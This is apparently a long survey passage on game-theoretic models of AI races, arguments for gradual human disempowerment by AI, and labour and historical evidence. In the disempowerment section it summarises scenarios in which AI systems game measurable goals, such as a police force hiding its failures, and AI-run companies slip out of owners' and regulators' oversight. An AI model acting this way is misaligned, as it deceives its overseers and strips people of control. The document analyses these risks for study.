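Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as capability. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire when there are only a few developers. The earlier *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer could achieve any level of safety, because that developer would have enough resources to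 both win and be careful. But it would also put one firm in charge of the technology, which people might fear for other reasons.

A more cautious competitor may not make a race much safer. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a contest in which players choose how tightly to restrict a technology that could destroy them all. The technology works better in the contest when they restrict it less. If no player chooses at random, they all end up with the same level of restrictions, even when some fear the catastrophe more than others. They can also be reckless when winning is worth much less to them than what they would lose in the catastrophe.

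### When the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, that the size of a shared catastrophe may have no effect at all on a competitor's decision to go first. Two competitors, which could be countries or firms, are deciding whether to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it, and the system is safe with probability π. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower receives a share S. An unsafe one costs each side D. The two can therefore expect:

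- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss from disaster, so the loss cancels when a competitor compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V is more than I/((1 − 2S)π), a threshold that does not include D.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (S = 0), the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the deployment cost is 8 and the disaster cost is 100. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 10, but the leader expects a profit only once V exceeds 35. At V = 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and deploys anyway, because a follower would expect to lose 20. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". If the disaster cost were 1,000 instead, the range would run from 10 to 260. A worse disaster does not deter the leader, and it widens the range in which a rational competitor deploys at an expected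 loss.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Peace holds if neither state strikes first, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. But holding back on AGI does not keep anyone safe if the rival deploys it.

A competitor that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to lead. If it gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70%, leading is worth an extra 10 when a disaster means a loss of 100, and 100 when it means a loss of 1,000. The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry, if they trust themselves more than their rivals.

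Tan's remedies change the rewards. In the first example, someone who counted both sides' losses would wait until V reached 60. Competitors would also wait until then if the follower were promised about 42% of the prize, or if whoever deployed first had to put down a deposit and would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could afford when the catastrophe is global. A smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.

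### When the danger stops the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

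Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so when both advance together, both earn more.

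The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike during a race that starts at the safety line. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in this example, no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps two level firms on the safety line forever. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, which is 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing by both firms is not.

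When the hazard is low, each firm expects to earn more if both race than if both pace, so the firms are not trapped. An agreement between them would not help, even if the public badly needed them to slow down. In the two-firm game, by contrast, both firms always prefer both being Careful to both being Fast.

Between the two cutoffs, the firms face something like a stag hunt. In the same example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Slowing down is therefore slightly worse than racing against a rival that will never slow down, but better if the rival would respond by slowing down too.

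Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader gains from pacing briefly, even against a rival that always races. Faster safety research also makes pacing more likely. If the danger above the line is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience has the same effect on pacing when the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety. But if safety research is already far behind, the leader keeps racing forever even when the risk is high, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to danger for too long.

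Pacing gets harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models become visible only when they deploy them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and if both then race, the rival can never catch up. At moderate risk, firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. At high risk, they can keep pacing whatever the lag, although a race is also possible. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research would shorten the lag, and a firm could benefit from inviting them.

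*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if it knew the other had. If they learn this too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Each firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. The firms race until disaster if they have little trust in each other, but two rational firms almost always stop if they have a lot.

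For firms with moderate trust, faster detection can at first do harm. Each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is safe again. In this model, information increases danger by making it worthwhile to wait, while Armstrong and his co-authors found that it can increase danger by revealing a close race. Both findings suggest that partial transparency could be worse than none in some races, though neither supports secrecy in general.

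### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, the risk of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision to go first, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a high enough risk rules out permanent racing. Both results are correct given their assumptions, and a small change to the two-firm game shows why they differ. Suppose two Fast firms cause a 10% risk of disaster, the same as one. A firm with a Fast rival then expects 4.5 − 0.1D from being Fast and 0.9 − 0.1D from being Careful. Being Fast is better by 3.6 however large D is, because the rival will create the same danger anyway. But D still matters if the rival is Careful. At D = 50, a firm would stay Careful as long as it expected its rival to.

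The risk of catastrophe therefore has no effect on a firm's choice only if the firm cannot change how likely the catastrophe is. Tan assumes this by comparing leading with following at the moment somebody deploys, when the chance of disaster is the same whoever goes first. The comparison omits the option of nobody deploying for another year. Deployment also ends the game, so there is no later round in which to reward restraint, and in the extreme case the follower gets nothing.

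In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pause, watch each other and respond, and a firm that falls behind still earns profits. The danger depends on the leading firm, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger until its rival catches up. A firm level with a rival that will never slow down cannot reduce the danger, and its position is much like the one Tan describes.

Tan accepts part of this. A 2025 game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the game describes competitors who have not yet started to race. Tan also expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is clearly far from being able to deploy, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the side behind sees that it is about to lose.

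Which assumptions suit AI better depends largely on whether one deployment can settle the contest. Fudenberg and Koh's seem closer to the truth while companies keep releasing improved models and overtaking each other. Tan's would fit better if a single system could give its owner a permanent lead, or if rivals could not see each other's progress. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, that choose between racing and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. Its size-of-victory parameter, W, has the same role as enmity, since the loser of a safe race receives 1 − W. The models therefore also differ in how much a country would lose by coming second.

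### An estimate of how much competition speeds things up

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three companies. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and another 5% goes to safety. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the potential gains of all three. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

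| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule delaying arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, without counting the public's losses. It would almost halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power.

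Gan explains the gap by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. Under a common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total risk over the period, by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company would wait only for a reduction of 8.3 points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

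The contest and each company's failure to count all the danger it causes multiply each other's effect on risk, so the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each company count all the danger it causes eliminates only 39% of that difference. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% rather than 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%.

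A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Dziuda and her co-authors are more hopeful about commitments because competitors in their model respond to a convincing one by slowing down too. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the prize. When the prize is small compared with what a company would keep anyway, rivals can respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

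Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Suppose the audits led every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety. The companies would then raise the share for capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If they put the same share into safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. A weakness of the model is that the companies leave no computing power for customers, whose payments do not count towards the companies' goals. A real company would hardly give up all its revenue for several months.

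In the model, openness works better than restraint by one company. If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

As in Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, the number of competitors affects the risk. Two companies would face a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four would face an 81% chance. Gan assumes here that an extra company adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may spend less on research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

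### What the models cannot show

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The exercise shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast, but it cannot show that they do or that the contest is why they race.

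The 69-month result depends on safety research continuing to pay off over time. If it did not, neither the racing companies nor a common rule would slow development in the model, because delay would only prolong the danger. The fit also fails if the period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, but argues that these surveys do not assume a full-speed race, which should be more dangerous than the average future. This is reasonable, but the estimate still depends on a probability that informed people dispute.

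The other models are less grounded in data. Nobody has measured enmity or the share of a prize that the second-placed country would keep, and Fudenberg and Koh chose the values in their examples for illustration. The models' results are still useful as conditional claims, for example that a longer lag makes pacing harder, but they do not show how many months would be too long for real companies.

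Better estimates of the risks and rewards would not always predict the outcome either. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. History, trust and public statements could all affect those expectations, but the equations mostly omit them. The models also treat each competitor as a single rational decision-maker who knows the odds. A company whose leaders underestimate the danger will behave as if D were small, and if its rivals are more worried, the two sides will disagree about which game they are playing.

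Some of the inputs could become measurable. Outside evaluators could record how long companies keep new models to themselves, and sales data could show how much a few months' lead is worth. The cost and likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened will be much harder to estimate, and in the two-firm game the cost alone determines whether the firms need a fine, reassurance or nothing.

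## How obedient AI systems could still leave people without influence

The models of AI races are mostly about whether competitors will hurry into a sudden disaster. People could also lose influence slowly, without a disaster, even if every AI system does what its operator asks. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people, and that AI could end this dependence.

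### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over that labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
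4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so when one drifts away from what people want, it can pull the others along.
6. If they all drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the influence people have without trying. Someone who buys a coffee depends on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. She can pay for it because somebody finds her work useful. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. An economy like that has to produce what people want and keep them fit to work, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them. People have never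 seen an economy that could do without them, so this protection is easy to overlook and its value is hard to judge.

Some critics of capitalism would reject the starting point. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy devoted to endless growth does not serve human wellbeing even now, so AI developed within it is unlikely to either. If this is right, people have less to lose than Kulveit and his co-authors suppose, but there are more harmful incentives for AI to pursue. Their argument can still hold, because an economy may treat people badly and still have to keep most of them fed.

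Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms to hand over work and decisions to AI because, as Dafoe also argues, firms that refuse will lose to those that accept. The law adds to this pressure, since employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but have few such obligations for software. And once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it and fewer firms pay for training, which makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. This could happen even if they overestimated AI.

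Culture has had a similar protection because harmful ideas have always needed living followers. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems that write and spread material could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A harmless-looking precedent is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce much the same personality in other companies' systems.

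Kulveit and his co-authors describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer but have less and less influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are marginal within modern states even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before. In the severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Even 1% of a vastly larger economy might feed everyone, so people would go hungry only if they lost their claim to that share as well as their jobs.

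### A state that stops living on wages

In an invented example, a government collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $80 billion from wages and $20 billion from company profits. It spends $10 billion on schools, which add $15 billion to the tax on wages because educated workers earn more. The government therefore has a financial reason to fund schools, even if it doesn't care about children. Then companies replace most of their workers with AI. Tax revenue rises to $200 billion, but only $8 billion of it comes from wages. If the return on schooling shrinks in proportion to the tax on wages, schools bring in $1.5 billion and still cost $10 billion. The government may keep funding them because voters want it to, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

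Bargaining power over the state also shifts from workers to AI companies. A strike by every worker used to put 80% of the tax on wages and profits at risk, even if profits held up, and now it threatens only 4%. An AI company that pays a quarter of all taxes can win much more by threatening to move abroad. It can also spend some of its profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and use the friendlier laws and public opinion to earn more. In this way, the economy, the state and culture could reinforce each other's drift.

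The closest real cases are states that live mainly on oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Norway is still thoroughly democratic despite its large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes wages and needs its people's work. Keeping democratic institutions through a windfall is much easier than keeping them when hardly anyone's work is needed.

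Voters in the invented country could still throw the government out, and there would be other checks on its power. Even a dictator needs human police officers and soldiers. They may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and if the government harms the communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Automated forces would remove both checks, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Obedient machines make this problem worse, because a government that can rely on them has to persuade fewer people.

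Taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would deal with poverty, but people who once funded the state would now depend on it. The economy would serve them only as long as the state did, and the state would have lost one reason to do so because it no longer relied on their taxes. Kulveit and his co-authors call this shifting the burden. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, also has doubts about relying on cash payments. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, he would rather spend the revenue from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers can demand better conditions when employers compete for them. Such jobs would give people more standing than payments would, but people would still depend on the state if it funded the jobs.

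All the AI systems in this example are obedient. The companies' systems raise profits, the tax office's software collects what the law requires, and the police machines follow the ministers' orders. Making them more obedient would not restore people's influence, which they lost when the state stopped needing their work.

### Earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that someone can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals that are hard to measure, such as less crime. A police force that relies on it might reduce reports by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. People notice and improve the measures for a while, but eventually that job becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Christiano thought there might be no clear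 moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

He was describing what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that people could lose influence even if they do build such AI.

In Andrew Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that don't begin to fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade increasingly with each other until they can run without anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered. Regulators lose track of them, and countries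 with strict rules relax them or decline. Eventually the companies use up farmland and water that people need to survive.

Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating themselves to keep up, and it ends the same way each time. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there whoever leads, and anyone who wanders off catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one person away, and Critch similarly doubts that aligning or shutting down a single company would be enough. The comparison explains the idea well, but Critch chose the ending of all three stories, so the fact that they agree isn't evidence that real economies would end up the same way.

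The companies in the story are also not wholly obedient, because training has given them objectives that nobody can read. A company whose AI served its shareholders would keep paying them, and would spend money on clean water if they ran short of it. The story works with obedient AI only if the owners give up oversight themselves. Suppose a board reviews its AI chief executive's plans every week. A rival that reviews plans once a month closes deals faster, so the board cuts its meetings too, though it would prefer that every board slow down. The AI is still following instructions when it stops asking the board for approval. This coordination failure seems possible, but the owners would all gain from an agreement and would have capable AI systems to help them negotiate one.

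### Whether people could stop it

People who own shares or land would have an income even if wages disappeared, as long as the law protected their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge: England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is better evidence that owners could lose power than that they could lose the means to live. Ownership would also do little for people who own almost nothing, unless governments gave them a share.

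Kulveit and his co-authors worry that elections could continue while AI systems made the real decisions, because politicians would ask those systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. But voters already rely on officials to draft laws they never read. It matters more whether voters can still remove a government that ignores them, and that depends on who controls the police and the army.

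Aligned AI might help people see the drift and reverse it, as Carl Shulman argued in the discussion under *What failure looks like*. If people had fairly well aligned AI, he wrote, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one of these two outcomes rather than a long period in between. He was replying to Christiano, who had just written that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

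Shulman is probably right that good advice would make the drift easier to notice, but acting on that advice would be harder. A firm whose AI adviser warned that everyone was losing influence would still lose business if it alone went back to human managers. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the same problem between countries. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. They include AI delegates and tools for collective bargaining among their possible remedies, but think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

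Delay would also make reversal harder. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Obedient AI workers would not stop them, but people would still depend on those workers, which is an ordinary case of lock-in.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist more than Kulveit and his co-authors suggest. He objects that they describe only feedback that speeds up disempowerment, and treat the public almost as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier workers did.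 Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies.

His "social singularity" is a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting very advanced AI. It could happen before that AI exists. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. A forecast of disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts, if enough people believe it and act.

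The complaint about onlookers is a little unfair, because Kulveit and his co-authors do consider people using the state to protect their jobs. They reply that companies would use their growing wealth to oppose such efforts. But they don't show which side would win, and Jedlička is right that the answer probably differs between countries. His own examples are only partly reassuring. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, which AI might change. Resistance therefore has its best chance before the replacement of workers is far along. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before people suddenly revolted, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

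People may be able to keep what they care about without controlling the AI systems themselves. Chin and colleagues set out four conditions for this. People must be able to set goals and change them. They must be able to keep observing what happens, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Those acting for them must also share their goals closely enough. In the invented country, citizens would still control their children's education if they could decide to keep the schools open, find out whether the schools were any good, and replace a government that closed them.

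This fits with Kulveit and his co-authors' *Gradual Disempowerment* better than it first appears. Chin and his co-authors regard its idea of disempowerment as similar to what they call losing control, and add that people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. Their conditions describe what people would need, while *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why institutions might stop providing it.

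### What the employment figures show so far

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a nonprofit called RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came mostly from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but it had hardly changed across the broader economy.

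RAISE US aims to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its report still lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible explanations for job losses. *Rough time for office workers* (Burning Glass Institute, 2026) dates the decline in jobs in the main white-collar industries to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared, so AI can hardly have started it. Output in those industries kept growing as jobs disappeared.

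*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 16% relative to others, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. This is better evidence that AI is responsible than a gap below an old trend, because interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

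Other studies disagree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse. It used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, across 321 occupations, and reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Part of the difference may be that figures for a whole occupation don't show what happens to its youngest workers. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes a report in which the firms that used AI most increased employment by about 10% in two years, although firms that are already growing may also be quicker to buy new tools.

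Adoption figures are even weaker evidence of who makes the decisions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of US adults who responded were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at work by mid-2025. But such a survey doesn't distinguish someone who gets help with emails from someone who lets AI choose the firm's suppliers.

### Telling disempowerment from ordinary automation

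Ordinary automation also destroys jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. If most of them find new work and pay keeps its usual share of national income, AI's effect will have been like that of earlier technologies, however painful the change. A long fall in that share, with few new jobs even when the economy grows quickly, would fit gradual disempowerment better, but it would not prove it, because the share can also fall when companies gain market power.

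Rising wages would not rule out disempowerment. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, because people are still needed for the rest, but collapse before AI can do everything. They therefore want statisticians to track more than pay, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, which seems a poor guide because laws can become complicated for reasons unrelated to AI.

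None of these measures shows directly whether people have lost influence. A country could let AI make most business decisions and still have voters who could reverse the arrangement. What happens when people object would be better evidence. A hospital might try to return a task to human staff and find that none are left who can do it. Voters might elect a government that promised to limit AI, only for it to abandon the limits because the companies paying most of the taxes threatened to leave. One such failure would be weak evidence, since governments break promises for many reasons, but a growing number across different countries would be hard to explain as ordinary automation.

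Researchers could also test this argument before the change is complete. Tax revenue will probably shift from wages to AI profits faster in some countries and regions than in others. If institutions serve people because they need them, governments where the shift is fastest should become less responsive to their citizens than equally rich governments that still rely on taxing wages. If the first group keeps funding schools and accepting election defeats as before, the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* is probably wrong, no matter how many jobs have been lost.

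## Historical evidence that competition forces adoption

If competition pushes societies to adopt new technologies, adoption should be faster when rivalry is more intense. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, between 1820 and 2008. They extended an existing database of how much of each technology each country had each year to more than 90,000 observations from nearly 160 countries. They measured adoption as the yearly growth in units per person. They stopped counting a technology once its heaviest user began to abandon it, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after getting telephones would not be counted as slow to adopt.

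As a measure of rivalry, they used how evenly power is spread among states. Each state has a share of world power, averaged over its shares of six resources: total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. If sᵢ is the share of state i and there are n states, then

concentration = √[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

This measure is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. With four states, shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.6. The actual value ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

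Milner and Solstad use a model to link an even spread of power among states to competition. In the model, a government decides how far to support a technology that consumers want but established firms oppose, and it may later have a dispute with another state. If one state is much stronger, the weaker one will back down regardless of what the government did about the technology. A little more technology therefore matters mostly against a rival of similar strength, and a state faces more such rivals when power is evenly spread.

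The data fit this prediction. Estimated growth in technology use was 4.26% a year when concentration was average and 5.6%, nearly a third faster, when it was one standard deviation below average. But the same estimate implies growth of about 2.9% a year when concentration was one standard deviation above average, so countries kept adopting technologies even when they had less to fear from each other.

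### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Concentration has only one value a year, so the 90,000 observations contain less information about rivalry than they appear to. Milner and Solstad also ran the test on 188 yearly averages, where concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in adoption. When they added the world's average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration shrank by more than a third. The effect was still clear, but other things that changed slowly over two centuries could be contributing to it.

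Causation could also run the other way, since technology makes states powerful, and two of the six resources, steel and energy, depend directly on it. The result held when Milner and Solstad removed those two, and when they left each country's own power out of its score. Past concentration also helped predict later adoption, while past adoption did not help predict concentration. They accept that this shows only which came first, and that the two probably influence each other in the long run.

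It is harder to say whether fear is the reason. Adoption might instead speed up when many states are powerful because no small group can easily keep a technology from everyone else, which makes machines easier to buy. Milner and Solstad acknowledge this but think it mattered little for most of the technologies they studied. In their favour, the effect grew by about 20% when they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy. But a large rise in military spending by neighbours and great powers was associated with only about a quarter of a percentage point of extra growth in adoption. I would expect a larger increase if governments were mainly afraid of attack.

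The Swedish case study shows the mechanism more directly. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been refusing to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed too. Landowners feared that industry would weaken their political power, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War began that October, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later financed the railways as finance minister, compared them to fortifications. People had long known that trains could carry troops, but the war made that use seem urgent. Nobody had attacked Sweden, so its politicians were responding to a danger they foresaw. Some of them may have wanted railways for commercial reasons and used the war as an argument, though, and it is hard to tell from speeches which ones did.

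### War and the growth of states

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used Seshat, a database of world history, to study why societies became larger, more hierarchical and more specialised in how they governed. Their data covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. Scholars have credited farming, the services that states provide (such as irrigation, roads and markets), class conflict, religion, and war with other societies. Turchin and his co-authors turned these theories into 17 measurable causes and tried over 100,000 combinations, using conditions in one century to predict complexity in the next.

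Only farming and war consistently predicted all three kinds of complexity. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry. In the model, the arrival of both roughly doubles a society's size over the next century (an increase of 0.32 on a log10 scale). Models that combined farming with state services fitted worse by 23 to 63 points on a standard scale where a gap of 10 is usually enough to dismiss the weaker model.

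The timing also fits, since empires of around three million square kilometres appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. Large states followed farming more slowly. The most common gap was about 2,000 years, and 23% of the regions that were farming by 500 BCE still had no large state in 1500. Large states probably did not give rise to cavalry, because stateless herders on the steppes north of the Black Sea invented it. The change was faster in Hawaii, where the islands had been divided among several chiefdoms. Soon after Western weapons arrived, Kamehameha I used them to unite the archipelago.

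As Turchin and his co-authors point out, however, horses and iron were also useful outside battle, since riders could carry orders across an empire and iron tools improved harvests. The researchers measure the intensity of warfare mainly by the variety and sophistication of weapons and armour, which they found closely related to a separate measure of fighting. Critics have attacked the causal reasoning in a companion paper based on the same database. Turchin replied on his blog that they knew only one approach to causation and lacked the expertise to judge his. His reply doesn't rule out an unmeasured factor behind both better weapons and bigger states.

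Even if war did drive the growth of states, century-long time steps are too coarse to show what people decided. A small society that became part of an empire might have copied its neighbours too late, refused to copy them, or joined willingly. Individual cases are better for distinguishing these possibilities.

### What Japan gave up

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. He told 80,000 Hours that they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, had popularized a similar claim in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Kirkus Reviews at the time called the episode "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

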